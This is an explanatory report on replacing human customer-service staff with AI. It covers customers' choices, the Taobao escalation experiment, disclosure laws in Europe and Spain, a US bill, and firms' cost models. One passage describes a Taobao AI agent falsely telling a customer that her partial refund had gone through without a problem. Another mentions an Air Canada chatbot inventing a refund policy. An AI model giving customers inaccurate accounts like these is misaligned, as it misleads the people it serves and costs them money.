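Here *V* is what solving the problem is worth to the customer, and *p*ᴬ and *p*ᴴ are the chances that the AI and the human will solve it. *W*ᴬ and *W*ᴴ are the costs of waiting for each, *D* is her dislike of dealing with a machine, and *F* is any fee for human service. All except the chances are in dollars.

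Suppose a customer has a problem that is worth $20 to her to solve. A person would solve it 90% of the time and charge no fee, but only after a 15-minute wait that she would pay $4.50 to avoid. The AI answers at once, but she would pay $2 not to talk to it. The human option is worth 0.9 × $20 − $4.50 = $13.50 to her, and the AI is worth *p*ᴬ × $20 − $2, where *p*ᴬ is its chance of success. She is therefore better off with the AI if *p*ᴬ is above 77.5%. Between 77.5% and 90%, she would choose the AI to avoid the wait, even though it is less reliable than the staff and less pleasant to deal with.

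The $2 is her human premium, the amount she would give up to be served by a person when the result is the same. Her time is worth 30 cents a minute in this example, so she would wait up to 6 minutes and 40 seconds for a human if the AI were equally reliable.

Changing one number at a time shows how much depends on the situation:

| Situation | Success rate the AI needs |
|---|---|
| Original example | 77.5% |
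| No queue for a person | 100% |
| Problem worth $5 | 40% |
| Problem worth $200 | 88.8% |
| $1 fee for a person | 72.5% |
| Embarrassing problem (she would pay $3 to avoid a person) | 52.5% |

The second row means that a customer who can reach a person immediately has almost no reason to try the AI, even if it is slightly better than the staff. A firm can therefore increase use of its chatbot by letting the phone queue grow, so high usage alone doesn't show that customers like it.

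The rule so far assumes that the customer gets nothing if the AI fails, but often she can still join the queue for a person, an option worth $13.50 to her. Starting with the AI is then worth *p*ᴬ × $20 + (1 − *p*ᴬ) × $13.50 − $2. This beats going straight to a person if the AI succeeds more than 31% of the time. If a failed attempt also costs her $3 in lost time and in explaining everything again, the AI must succeed more than 53% of the time.

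This may explain why customers insist on access to a person while saying that AI makes things easier. Trying the machine is less risky when they can reliably reach a person. In Gartner's survey, customers who were unwilling to use AI most often said that being able to switch to a human might change their minds. Kagan and colleagues' results suggest a limit, however, because people avoid two-stage service more than the time it takes would justify. *Customer Service Operations (2026)*, a formal model of the same choice, therefore includes a separate penalty for being transferred, as well as each customer's preferences about bots and agents.

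The rule is a simplification, and customers in a hurry don't work out probabilities. It is useful mainly because it separates reasons that surveys combine. A customer who says "I prefer a human" may dislike machines, expect them to fail, or never have had to wait long for a person, and a firm would respond differently to each reason.

### Stakes and embarrassment

Customers expect an AI to be more reliable when more money is at stake, even if their feelings about machines don't change. If a problem involves $5, avoiding the queue is worth nearly as much to them as solving it, but if it involves $200, the queue hardly matters and the AI has to be nearly as reliable as a person. Kagan and colleagues found that people used chatbots less when the stakes were higher. People also used them less when the experiment made the difference between human and machine more realistic, which suggests that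 more artificial experiments understate people's reluctance to use chatbots.

People give similar reasons in surveys. *Should This Call Be AI or Human?*, from Answering Service Care, another telephone answering company, reports that people demand a human when a call involves complexity (40%), money (39%), an existing problem (38%) or accountability (36%). Accountability differs somewhat from a higher chance of success, since a customer may want a named employee to promise to call back so that she can complain to him if he doesn't.

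Embarrassment has the opposite effect and can make *D* negative, meaning the customer would pay to avoid a person, as with the campus parcels. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, fear of judgement also led many people to prefer an AI to a human stranger, and it predicted their choice almost as strongly as the quality of support they expected.

This fear was partly mistaken, because participants who then talked to a person found that person much less judgemental than they had expected. But a customer who avoids people out of embarrassment won't find this out. An AI service for debt, sexual health or addiction might therefore attract people who would never have called a human, in which case it would add customers without replacing much staff time.

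Customers can also value a human more when they want emotional support, and they then have more reason to wait for one than a customer who wants a refund. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes an experiment in which people could get an immediate AI reply or wait for a human one, and many were willing to wait a substantial time.

### Past failures

Customers decide whether to use an automated system based on how likely they think it is to succeed. If a firm installs a much better system, customers who remember the old one may avoid it and never learn that it has improved. Only 27% of respondents to Gartner's survey said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience.

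If people acted on that answer, small differences in a chatbot's reliability would greatly affect how many users it kept. Suppose a chatbot fails in 10% of contacts and 73% of the customers it fails never return to it. It loses 7.3% of its users with each round of contacts, so 47% are left after ten rounds. If it fails in 2% of contacts, 86% are left. Real customers are probably more forgiving, especially if the alternative is a long queue. Still, the calculation supports the advice of Gartner's analyst Eric Keller to start with a few kinds of request that the chatbot can reliably resolve and add others later.

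A firm's mistakes may also hurt other firms. Customers who have struggled with their bank's chatbot may expect the same from their electricity company's, and they cannot easily tell a 2022 system from a 2026 one before using it. That would help explain why opinion has improved so much less than the technology.

### Familiarity and age

More people now use AI in private life. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (February 2026), 49% of US adults said they use AI chatbots. In August 2024, 33% said they had ever used one. The survey didn't ask about customer service, so it doesn't show whether these people also welcome AI when they call a company.

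Direct experience seems to improve people's opinion of the particular thing they tried. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, participants who had wanted a human but talked to an AI for five minutes came to rate its emotional support as highly as its supporters had at the start.

The benefit doesn't seem to spread far, though. In Consumer Reports' poll, 47% of people who had recently used an AI tool would be very comfortable letting AI choose the fastest way home, compared with 25% of other people. But only 6% of users and 4% of non-users were very comfortable with an algorithm that sets car insurance premiums from driving data. Users know that a navigation system is meant to get them home, whereas an insurer's algorithm may cost them money. Similarly, The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports a Johns Hopkins University poll in which more than 73% of 2,122 US adults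 wanted a legal right to deal with a person in medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices. Even those with the most positive views of AI wanted this right.

The evidence on age is inconsistent. Answering Service Care found that 40% of Americans aged 25 to 34 would prefer AI to answer an emergency call, compared with 22% of all adults, while 78% of those over 55 insisted on a human. A survey of 503 adults in the United States and Canada by the research firm Metrigy (2026) also found people aged 45 and older more reluctant. However, Consumer Reports' much larger poll found no notable demographic differences in how comfortable people were with AI in financial situations. Gallup reports that Americans, especially young adults, became less positive about AI in 2026. Companies therefore can't assume that resistance will disappear as younger customers replace older ones.

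### Telling customers it is a machine

In Consumer Reports' poll, 74% strongly agreed that they wanted financial companies to tell them when AI was involved, and another 18% somewhat agreed. A sales experiment mentioned in Choi and colleagues' debt-collection study has given firms reason to hesitate before telling customers they are dealing with an AI system.

In *Machines versus Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. When customers weren't told they were talking to a chatbot, it sold four times as much as inexperienced workers. Telling them at the start cut purchases by about 80%. Customers who were told thought the bot knew less and had less empathy, although it was the same bot. The drop was smaller if customers were told later or had used AI before.

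The result is now mainly of historical interest because the calls were highly structured and made by a system that predates modern language models. In 2019, a customer could reasonably expect a talking machine to be useless. The calls were also unsolicited. Under the rule above, a customer with no problem to solve gains very little by staying on the line, so even a mild dislike is enough to make her hang up. A customer with a missing parcel has a better reason to stay. The 80% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many people would abandon an AI service agent they had called themselves.

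Nobody seems to have published a comparable sales experiment with a modern voice agent. The closest recent field result is the low refusal rate in the Philippine job interviews, but those applicants had much more to gain from the call than people who receive a sales pitch.

The effect of disclosure also seems to depend on how the conversation goes. RetailWire's *Should retailers continue the chatbot deception?* reports research by Nika Mozafari and colleagues in which disclosure made customers less trusting, and so less likely to stay with the company, when the service was very important to them. Disclosure helped when the chatbot couldn't solve the problem. Mozafari suggests that customers could then understand why it had failed, and that they forgive a chatbot more easily than a person. A firm that doesn't disclose its chatbot may therefore gain some sales when the conversation goes well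 but do worse when it doesn't, and it risks customers finding out.

### Jobs that people want to keep human

Some people object to AI in certain jobs however well it performs. Under the rule, no success rate or saving in time would make up for *D*. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School (2025) tried to separate this objection from doubts about quality. They surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. For each occupation they were shown, participants gave one rating with today's AI in mind and then another while imagining an AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost. They also answered questions designed to measure whether they found using AI in that job morally repugnant.

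The public supported automating 30% of the occupations with today's AI and 58% with better and cheaper AI, so much of the resistance was about performance. Better performance made no difference for a small group of occupations that included clergy, childcare workers and therapists. According to *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* from Poznań University of Economics and Business, 94% to 96% of respondents endorsed AI as a tool that supports human workers.

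Most service jobs appear to be outside the protected group. Cashiering was one of the occupations where people would accept more automation than AI could yet provide. In school psychology, however, AI was becoming capable of work that people didn't want it to do.

The averages are more reliable than the results for single occupations. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reports 23,570 occupation ratings, with about 25 people rating each occupation. That is too few to place any one job precisely.

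People's behaviour also raises doubts about how firm these objections are. Therapists are in the protected group, yet 10% of US adults told Pew Research Center that they use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and most participants in Shi and colleagues' experiments chose an AI over a human stranger. These people may see no contradiction between confiding in a chatbot and thinking it wrong for a clinic to dismiss its therapists.

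Moral objections may protect jobs more through politics than through customers' choices. A customer who objects to AI therapists in principle may still use one if it is free and human therapists have a six-month waiting list. As a voter, she can support a law that reserves the job for humans without giving up anything that day.

### Customers who send their own agents

All of this assumes that the customer takes part in the conversation, but she may soon leave it to an AI agent of her own. Her agent could contact the shop, report the missing parcel, answer the shop's questions and tell her when the £60 arrives. She would never speak to the shop's service agent, so she would have no reason to care whether it was human or pleasant to talk to.

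In Gartner's survey, 58% of customers who use generative AI had already used it to complete a task on their behalf, as had 74% of business customers who use it. Gartner says customers now expect AI to do things such as book appointments, submit documents and escalate requests. The survey figures cover AI use in general, so they don't show how many people have used an AI agent to dispute something with a company.

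Removing the dislike lowers the success rate the company's AI needs in the original example from 77.5% to 67.5%. But the customer's agent can also wait on hold for her. If she isn't in a hurry, the queue no longer matters, and the company's AI needs to succeed 90% of the time, as often as its staff do. Personal agents could therefore send more requests to human workers, at least until the company's AI is as good as they are. If software did the waiting, queues would no longer discourage people from pursuing small claims. A company could respond by charging for human service. A $1 fee would lower the success rate its AI needs to 85%.

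Consumer Reports asked people how they would feel about an AI agent acting for them without asking for approval each time. Only 32% would be comfortable even with letting it move money between their own accounts to avoid fees, and 54% would be very uncomfortable letting it apply for a loan or credit card. The most popular safeguard, which would reassure 47%, was being able to speak to a human at any time to stop the agent. So people who use an AI agent to deal with a company may still want a person to call if the agent makes a mistake.

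*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults with experience of AI about 45 tasks that an agent might do. They were more willing to hand over communication and travel tasks than those involving physical or mental health. People who expected to save money wanted more automation, and those who expected to lose some personal fulfilment wanted less. Many were happy for an agent to do most of the work as long as they kept the final decision. That would suit a refund, where the agent could do everything except decide whether to accept the shop's offer.

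An agent also has to know what its owner wants. She might prefer a replacement parcel tomorrow to a full refund next week, but not think to mention it. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared giving an AI written instructions with giving it a record of the person's own choices. As few as two choices predicted what people wanted as well as their written prompts did. Participants often mistakenly picked the less accurate method. So an agent that has watched its owner shop for a year may represent her better than one that relies on what she tells it.

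Wheeler and colleagues cite experiments on negotiation between AI agents in which consumers who relied on weaker models systematically lost money. Today a sympathetic employee may notice that a customer has misunderstood an offer and help her. If two AI agents negotiate instead, nobody at the company hears her hesitate, and the result may depend on how good an agent she can afford.

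## Handing a customer over to a person, and the laws that require it

Customers are more willing to try a machine when they know they can reach a person if it fails. Call centres use "escalation" to mean transferring a conversation from an AI service agent to a human worker. The worker then has to deal with both the original problem and the machine's effect on the customer's mood. Some governments now regulate when customers must be able to reach a person, so firms can't always choose how many staff to keep.

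### How a transfer works

A firm first decides which requests go to the AI. Software then uses the customer's opening message or menu choice to send standard requests to the AI and the rest to staff.

A person may take over from the AI before it finishes if the customer asks for one or makes a request outside the AI's instructions. A person may also take over if monitoring software detects that the customer is getting angry, or if a worker watching the conversation decides to step in.

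The information the worker receives depends on how the firm has connected its systems. Ideally, she gets the transcript, the customer's confirmed identity and a list of what the AI has already tried. At worst, she gets the call and no information about it. By then, the woman with the missing parcel may have spelled out her name and email address and repeated her order number. If the customer has to start again, she has some reason to be angrier with the firm than she was about the parcel.

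### 680,676 chats on Taobao

The best evidence on these transfers comes from Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace owned by Alibaba, where about 38,000 remote gig workers answered customers by text in 2024. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised experiment that Alibaba ran there from 15 to 31 August 2024. Of the 647 workers involved, 302 worked with an AI service agent that Alibaba had developed that May, and the other 345 handled every chat themselves. The data cover 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before the experiment, so the researchers could compare how each group's results changed.

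The agent used a language model to identify the problem, ask questions and apply Taobao's standard procedures. A human supervisor watched each chat while handling other customers, typically with about three chats open at once. One monitoring program checked the customer's messages for signs of frustration, and another checked for requests that had gone beyond what the AI could do. If either detected a problem, the supervisor took over and finished the chat. She could also take over without an alert.

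Alibaba judged only 5.8% of the chats suitable for the AI. These chats became 16.8% shorter on average (15.5% if the paper's logarithmic estimate is converted exactly), and customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within a week rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. When the researchers analysed the data by the hour instead of by the day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant, so the AI may have left slightly more problems unsolved.

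Chats differed widely depending on how they ended, which the averages don't show. The researchers matched each AI chat with a similar one that a person had handled from the start. The table shows the differences, with durations converted exactly.

| How the AI's part ended | Share of AI chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | no clear change | −0.86 |
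| Software detected a request beyond the AI | 44.1% | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Worker stepped in without an alert | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Software detected frustration | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |

The AI finished about a third of its chats without human help. Those chats made up roughly 2% of all Taobao chats in the experiment, so the AI was far from replacing the workforce.

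Transfers worked well after technical failures. They took longer than a purely human chat, but customers were about as satisfied and no more likely to come back. When customers were already frustrated before the transfer, workers did much worse on every measure.

Weighting each row by its share of chats suggests that about two thirds of the loss in ratings came from chats that the AI finished alone, so failed rescues were not the main cause. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the AI's style of communication, because the AI resolved these problems as often as people did. Some customers may also have disliked being served by a machine.

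The table's last row probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers matched chats on how they began, including the type of problem and the tone of the customer's first message, but defined the frustrated group by what happened later. Some of the matched human chats must have gone badly too, but many presumably didn't, so the row compares conversations that had gone wrong with a mixture of good and bad ones. The same bias favours the chats that the AI finished alone, since those went smoothly enough for nobody to intervene. Even so, customers rated them much lower.

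### Why late rescues failed

A worker may have to take over a complaint that the AI has failed to resolve. In one transcript in the paper, a customer had paid 653 for a product but was refunded only 598. The AI apologised, then told her that the refund had gone through without a problem. She asked again where her money was. A worker took over, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and paid her the rest.

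Wang and colleagues think timing explains much of the difference between successful and unsuccessful transfers. The software usually detected early that a request was beyond the AI, when the customer was only moderately annoyed, but it detected frustration much later. The paper's averages imply that customers had roughly seven exchanges with the AI before a transfer for frustration, and about three before a transfer for a request the AI couldn't handle.

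Workers also seem to have made less effort with customers who were already frustrated. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical transfer. They asked fewer questions, offered weaker solutions and took the initiative less often, according to a language model that scored the transcripts. Their messages were just as empathic. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they think nothing they do will help.

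The evidence for this is modest. A drop of one message in ten is small, and after seven exchanges the AI may already have asked the obvious questions. The workers' pay may also have contributed. Taobao paid them per chat and added a bonus for quality, but the paper mentions that bonus only for chats unsuitable for the AI. If workers earned the same for an AI chat whatever the customer thought of it, they had good reason to finish the difficult ones quickly.

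Workers who stepped in without an alert did so early, and their customers were, if anything, less likely to come back. This fits the timing explanation, but the workers chose those chats and may have picked the ones they thought they could save.

Earlier transfers also mean more unnecessary ones. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 conversations will end with an angry customer, and an early warning sign, such as a repeated question, appears in 80 of those and in 180 of the others. A firm that transfers customers at the first sign makes 260 transfers, 180 of them for customers who would have stayed calm. If it waits until the anger is obvious, it makes only 100, but all of them come late. Better detection would reduce this tradeoff, but until it arrives, a firm that wants to transfer customers before they get angry will need more staff than the AI's failures alone would require.

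### Better service in the other chats

Chats that the AI never handled also improved in the experiment. Customers whose requests went straight to a worker with AI support rated the service 0.09 points higher, and their chats were 1.8% shorter. These workers switched away from such chats less often and spent about six seconds less per chat attending to something else. Wang and colleagues conclude that the AI took over some of the workers' routine work, which let them give more attention to customers who needed it.

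Six seconds is not much in a chat that lasts nearly eight minutes, so other explanations are possible. For example, workers may have put their spare effort into these chats if quality earned a bonus only there. But even a small improvement matters when it affects 94% of chats. A gain of 0.091 points in these and a loss of 0.412 in the rest average out to a gain of about 0.06. The paper's estimate for all chats is 0.055, which is too small to distinguish from no change.

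An AI can therefore annoy the customers it serves without lowering a firm's average rating, if it serves few customers and its supervisors make good use of the time it saves. This is less likely when the AI handles half of all conversations and the firm has cut its staff to match.

### What newer systems might change

There seems to be no randomised experiment yet on transfers from a 2026 AI system to a person. Technical failures should now be much rarer than on Taobao, since text agents complete far more tasks in tests such as τ-bench than they did in 2024.

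A more capable AI could lower customers' ratings. The technical transfers on Taobao caused no loss of satisfaction, because a person finished the chat. If the AI had finished all those chats alone, and customers had disliked them as much as its other solo chats, the average loss in AI chats would have risen from about 0.45 points to 0.82.

Customers may dislike newer systems less, as the satisfaction scores of Nubank's best agent suggest. The Taobao results are probably a better guide to how frustration builds before a transfer than to how often a current system would need one.

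### The work that remains

If AI takes the easy requests, staff spend their days on the difficult ones. The hypothetical call centre from the beginning of this report kept 75 of its 100 workers after the AI took over the easy calls, and each now answers 40 calls a day instead of 50. If 500 of the 5,000 daily callers are angry and the AI settles only calls from calm customers, each remaining worker speaks to nearly seven angry callers a day instead of five, or one in six callers instead of one in ten. If the AI angers another 100 customers a day before passing them on, the number rises to eight.

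Workers may also earn less. A worker who earns £2 a call makes £100 a day from 50 calls but only £80 from 40, although the work has become harder. A firm that pays by the call, as Taobao does, would have to pay more per call to keep her earnings the same.

New workers could also lose the simple calls they now learn from. A beginner can use these calls to practise looking up orders and calming people down before handling a disputed refund. This matters a great deal where turnover is high. Workers in the Taobao experiment had been with the firm for about a year on average, so it must constantly train new ones.

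Firms could replace some of this practice. A language model can play an angry customer and coach the trainee, and an AI assistant can suggest answers during real calls. It is less clear whether a worker who has always had suggestions could handle the cases that reach her because the AI can't handle them.

Wang and colleagues describe a related choice between specialists who only supervise AI chats and workers who also serve customers themselves. Specialists might notice customers' frustration sooner. But they would deal mainly with customers the AI had failed to help, which could exhaust them, and they might gradually forget how to handle a request from start to finish. Workers who do both jobs keep their skills and can give more attention to the chats that need it, but may notice trouble too late. These risks are plausible, but a 17-day experiment was too short to measure exhaustion or lost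 skills.

### Europe: telling people it is a machine

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads this duty, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

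The rule covers customer-support chatbots and voice agents, including those a company develops for its own use. A voice agent should state at the start of the call that it is an AI. A distinctive tone, a line in the terms and conditions or the vague word "assistant" is not enough by itself. One clear notice is usually enough, but the Commission thinks reminders will probably be needed in riskier settings, such as complaints handling, financial advice and long conversations with people in distress. The system must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks.

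The Act makes an exception when the use of AI is obvious, but the Commission limits this to cases that leave almost no doubt. A chatbot on a public helpdesk doesn't qualify. An AI agent that contacts a shop for a customer must also disclose to any employee it deals with that it is an AI and whom it represents.

Under the disclosure duty, firms may still replace staff with an AI that does the whole job, as long as it tells people it is an AI. This requirement probably matters little to a customer calling about a missing parcel and more to a firm making unsolicited sales calls. In debt collection, European lenders can't let borrowers think a machine is human to keep them feeling obliged to repay.

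The rule may also encourage firms to use AI to help workers rather than replace them. When AI helps a worker write to a customer, the customer is not dealing with the AI directly, so this provision doesn't require the firm to disclose it. This holds only if the worker properly reviews the AI's replies and sends them as the person responsible for the conversation. A firm can't avoid the duty merely because an employee could have intervened. Where customers strongly prefer people, a company might therefore keep staff to review and send AI drafts, even if the AI could reply alone.

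### Spain: a person within three minutes

Spain's customer-service law, *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025), goes further. Companies may not use answering machines or similar systems as the only way to reach them. They must let customers who contact them by phone or electronically ask for a person at any point, starting from the main menu. On average, 95% of those requests must get an answer in less than three minutes. A customer unhappy with the first worker can ask for a supervisor, and the company may not cut her off because the wait is too long.

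The law covers utilities, passenger transport and postal services whatever the company's size. Other consumer businesses fall under it if they or their corporate group have at least 250 workers, more than €50 million in annual turnover or a balance sheet above €43 million. Banks and telecoms companies follow their own sector's rules first. Telecoms companies, for example, may make customers go through an automated system first as long as they can eventually reach a person, and the companies don't have to offer a supervisor.

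The law took effect on 28 December 2025, but companies have twelve months to adapt. El Derecho's *Ley 10/2025 de atención a la clientela*, a legal guide from November 2026, gives 28 December 2026 as the end of that period. The preamble mentions six months, but the binding provision sets twelve. As of early December 2026, most companies therefore still have a few weeks to comply. After that, they must be able to prove that they comply, and breaches count as consumer offences.

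The law doesn't reserve any task for people. An AI may answer every call first and settle as many as customers allow. But customers' preferences now set a minimum for human work. If a share *r* of callers ask for a person immediately, and the AI settles a share *s* of the other calls, people must handle a share of

*r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*)

If 30% of callers ask for a person and the AI settles 80% of the remaining calls, staff still handle 44% of all calls. Raising the AI's success rate to 95% would lower this to 33.5%. Persuading more customers to try the AI, so that only 10% ask for a person, would lower it to 28% even if the AI's success rate stayed at 80%.

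The three-minute standard makes customers harder to persuade. In the earlier example of a customer with a $20 problem and a 15-minute queue, the AI was worth trying first if it succeeded more than 31% of the time. If she can reach a person in three minutes, that threshold rises to 69%. Spanish companies also have to provide customer service for free, so they can't use a fee to discourage her from talking to a person.

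Customers may ask for a person less often as they get used to a system. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Voice‐based AI in call center customer service*, studied a large telecoms company that replaced its phone menus with an older kind of voice AI. Requests for a person rose only temporarily, and complaints fell and stayed lower. But when the system failed to recognise what callers said, both complaints and requests for a person increased. A Spanish company with a poor voice agent would have to employ people to answer those requests quickly.

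### The United States: a right that is still a bill

In the United States, Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice proposed a similar right in July 2025 in the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*. According to Congress.wiki, a site that summarises legislation, the bill would require companies to disclose when they use AI in customer service and to transfer customers immediately to a person in the United States if they ask. The site says the House version would let callers ask with a simple voice command such as "agent" where possible.

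There would be exceptions, such as for emergency services. TCPAWorld's *TALK TO A HUMAN OR PAY THE PRICE* (2025) explains that companies would have to certify their compliance to the Federal Trade Commission each year. PolicyRisk reports fines of up to $10,000 a day for violations.

The bill has not become law, and the Senate version was still in committee in March 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the next Congress convenes in January 2027, it lapses and its supporters will have to introduce it again. Even if the bill passes, its customer service rules would take effect only a year after the president signed it.

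If it passed, it would set a minimum on human work, as the Spanish law does, and require that work to be done in the United States. Foreign call centres would be hit harder than American ones, because a customer who reached a worker in Manila could also insist on a worker in the United States. The bill would also bar companies that move call-centre work abroad, but not those that automate it, from federal grants and guaranteed loans. A company that wants to cut its American staff could therefore find AI more attractive than moving the work overseas, although it would still need enough workers in the country to take calls from customers who refuse the machine.

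### American states: reserving therapy for people

Some American states go beyond disclosure and require human involvement. Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025, and it took effect immediately. The act prohibits companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides the therapy. Professionals may use AI for administrative and supporting work, but they can't let it make therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients on its own. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation.

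Since July 2025, Nevada has prohibited AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide professional mental health care, and has mostly limited therapists' use of AI to administrative tasks. Utah's lighter law, from May 2025, allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, and restricts how companies use what people tell the chatbots.

The Illinois law blocks employers from replacing workers with AI more firmly than any of the customer-service rules, because it applies even if the client prefers the machine and the machine works better. A clinic there couldn't replace its therapists with a system like Therabot, but it could still use AI to prepare notes or schedule appointments, which might let each therapist see more clients.

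The protection is much weaker outside the clinic. The Illinois law exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, and people can still tell a general chatbot about their panic attacks. If some of these people would otherwise have paid for a therapist, therapists could lose clients to AI even if no clinic replaces its therapists.

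## When replacing staff pays the firm

Laws and customers' preferences limit how much of its service a firm can automate. Within those limits, a firm will usually automate if that costs less than paying staff.

### The cost of one contact

For a single contact, replacing a worker pays if

*c*ᴬ + *e* × *c*ᴱ + *d* × *L* < *c*ᴴ

Here *c*ᴬ is the cost of the AI and *c*ᴴ is the cost of a worker. The escalation rate *e* is the share of contacts that the AI passes to a person, and *c*ᴱ is the cost of that person's time. In the last term, *d* is the extra chance that a customer leaves because an AI served her, and *L* is the profit the firm loses if she does.

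Suppose a worker costs $6 per contact and the AI costs $1. The AI escalates 35% of contacts, and each of these costs $7.50 in worker time because the problem is harder and the customer may have to explain it again. The firm spends $1 + 0.35 × $7.50, or about $3.62 per contact, and saves about $2.38. If each lost customer costs the firm $300, the saving is wiped out when the AI loses about one more customer per 126 contacts (0.8%) than workers would.

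The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Saving before lost customers | Extra departures that cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $2.38 | 0.79% |
| AI costs $0.20 | $3.18 | 1.06% |
| AI escalates 15% of contacts | $3.88 | 1.29% |
| AI escalates 60% of contacts | $0.50 | 0.17% |
| Lost customer costs $3,000 | $2.38 | 0.08% |
| Staff cost a third as much | $0.13 | 0.04% |

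In this example, the firm would gain more from better AI than from cheaper AI. Free AI would save it another $1 per contact, while AI that never had to escalate would save it another $2.63. A firm that already sends its calls to low-paid workers abroad has little to gain from AI at these prices.

The rule covers only costs that vary with each contact. If the system also costs $500,000 a year to build and maintain, the firm needs about 210,000 contacts a year to break even, so a shop with 50,000 would lose money on it. These fixed costs can be large. *AI ROI falls short for customer service* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the organisations Gartner considers most advanced spend nearly 1.8 times as much on data and knowledge management as on the AI applications themselves.

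Mistakes cost money too. An Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to pay the customer $880 (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again, a new landmark*). At the savings per contact in the example, that payment would use up the savings from about 370 contacts.

To save the $6, the firm must also pay for fewer hours, avoid hiring someone, or use the freed time for other useful work. A worker who takes five fewer calls a day but works the same shift still gets the same pay. Gartner's Eric Keller reports that AI saves service teams about 5.5 hours a week, but that much of this time doesn't go to more valuable work.

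Customer departures are the hardest cost to measure. Suppose 5% of customers would leave within six months anyway. To detect reliably that AI raises this to 5.8%, a firm would need about 12,500 customers in each group of an experiment. It would also have to wait six months for the result, while the savings on wages show up within weeks. Firms that judge by early results will therefore tend to automate too much.

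### Captive customers and competition

Annoyed customers are more likely to leave when switching is easy. Suppose AI service makes 5% of customers want to change supplier. A household usually can't change its water company, so the company keeps the whole $2.38 saving. If switching takes an hour of paperwork and only one in ten of these customers does it, the firm loses $1.50 per contact from departures and still gains 88 cents. If switching takes two taps on a phone and half of them do it, the firm loses $7.50 per contact, far more than it saves.

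A firm with captive customers may even profit when its AI fails, because customers who give up take no staff time. This is a good reason for laws like Spain's to cover utilities of any size.

Competition doesn't always protect human service. Firms that automate can cut their prices, and a rival that keeps its staff may lose more customers over price than it gains through its service. If every competitor uses AI, an annoyed customer has less reason to leave, since she would deal with a machine at the next firm too. A firm that offers human service can still attract customers willing to pay for it, so the market may split between cheaper automated firms and more expensive staffed ones.

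Firms can therefore have good reasons to automate even when customers dislike it. The customer in the earlier example would pay $2 to avoid talking to a machine. If automation saves $2.38 and the firm passes on $2.10 in lower prices, both gain. In practice, a firm spreads the saving over all its customers, including those who never call, and it may keep most of it if competition is weak. Many customers also compare prices when they choose a company and think about its helpline only when something goes wrong.

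Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the Swedish payments company Klarna (2025), told investors that firms will soon be unable to rely on captive customers. He said banks have kept callers on hold for 45 minutes and big technology companies have offered little more than FAQ pages. He expects AI agents to make switching easy by moving people's data between providers. He was promoting Klarna as a rival to those companies, but the argument is plausible. However, a personal AI agent wouldn't need human contact, so it would be more likely to switch providers over unresolved problems than over a lack of human staff.

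### What happened at Klarna

Klarna is the best-known test of replacing service staff with AI, and people on both sides of the debate cite it as proof. Most of the evidence comes from the company itself, which was preparing to go public.

Klarna had stopped hiring except for engineers by the time its AI assistant launched in February 2024. According to OpenAI's *Klarna*, the assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer service chats. OpenAI, which supplied the model, said that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, satisfied customers as much as human agents did, and cut repeat inquiries by 25%. Customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11. The companies expected it to improve Klarna's profit by $40 million that year.

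The figure of 700 describes an amount of work, and Klarna had not dismissed 700 people. Its headcount had already fallen by about a quarter, but a spokesperson said that AI did not directly explain the drop (Hogg, 2024, *Klarna froze hiring because of AI. Now it says its chatbot does*).

If the first month's volume had continued all year, the $40 million saving would come to about $1.45 per conversation. In late 2025, Klarna put its average annual revenue at about $28 per active customer and $130 per user of its payment card. If each departure costs the company a year's revenue, AI service would cancel the saving by driving away an average customer in about 5% of conversations, or a card user in only 1.1%. Klarna could therefore lose quite a few occasional shoppers and still save money, but it was trying to turn them into banking customers, who are much more expensive to lose.

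Siemiatkowski's claims grew bolder during 2024. According to Fortune (2024), he presented one set of results through an AI-generated version of himself to show that AI could eventually replace all jobs.

In May 2025 he changed course. He told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost when organising its service, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. Ivanova reports that Klarna was trying out what he called an "Uber type of setup", in which freelance workers choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden.

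The reversal was smaller than the headlines suggested. At that point the new scheme had two workers, Klarna still did not replace employees who left, and a spokesperson described the company as "very much still AI-first". A flexible workforce also suits a firm whose AI takes most requests, because the firm pays people only when there is work for them, and the workers risk earning less in a quiet week.

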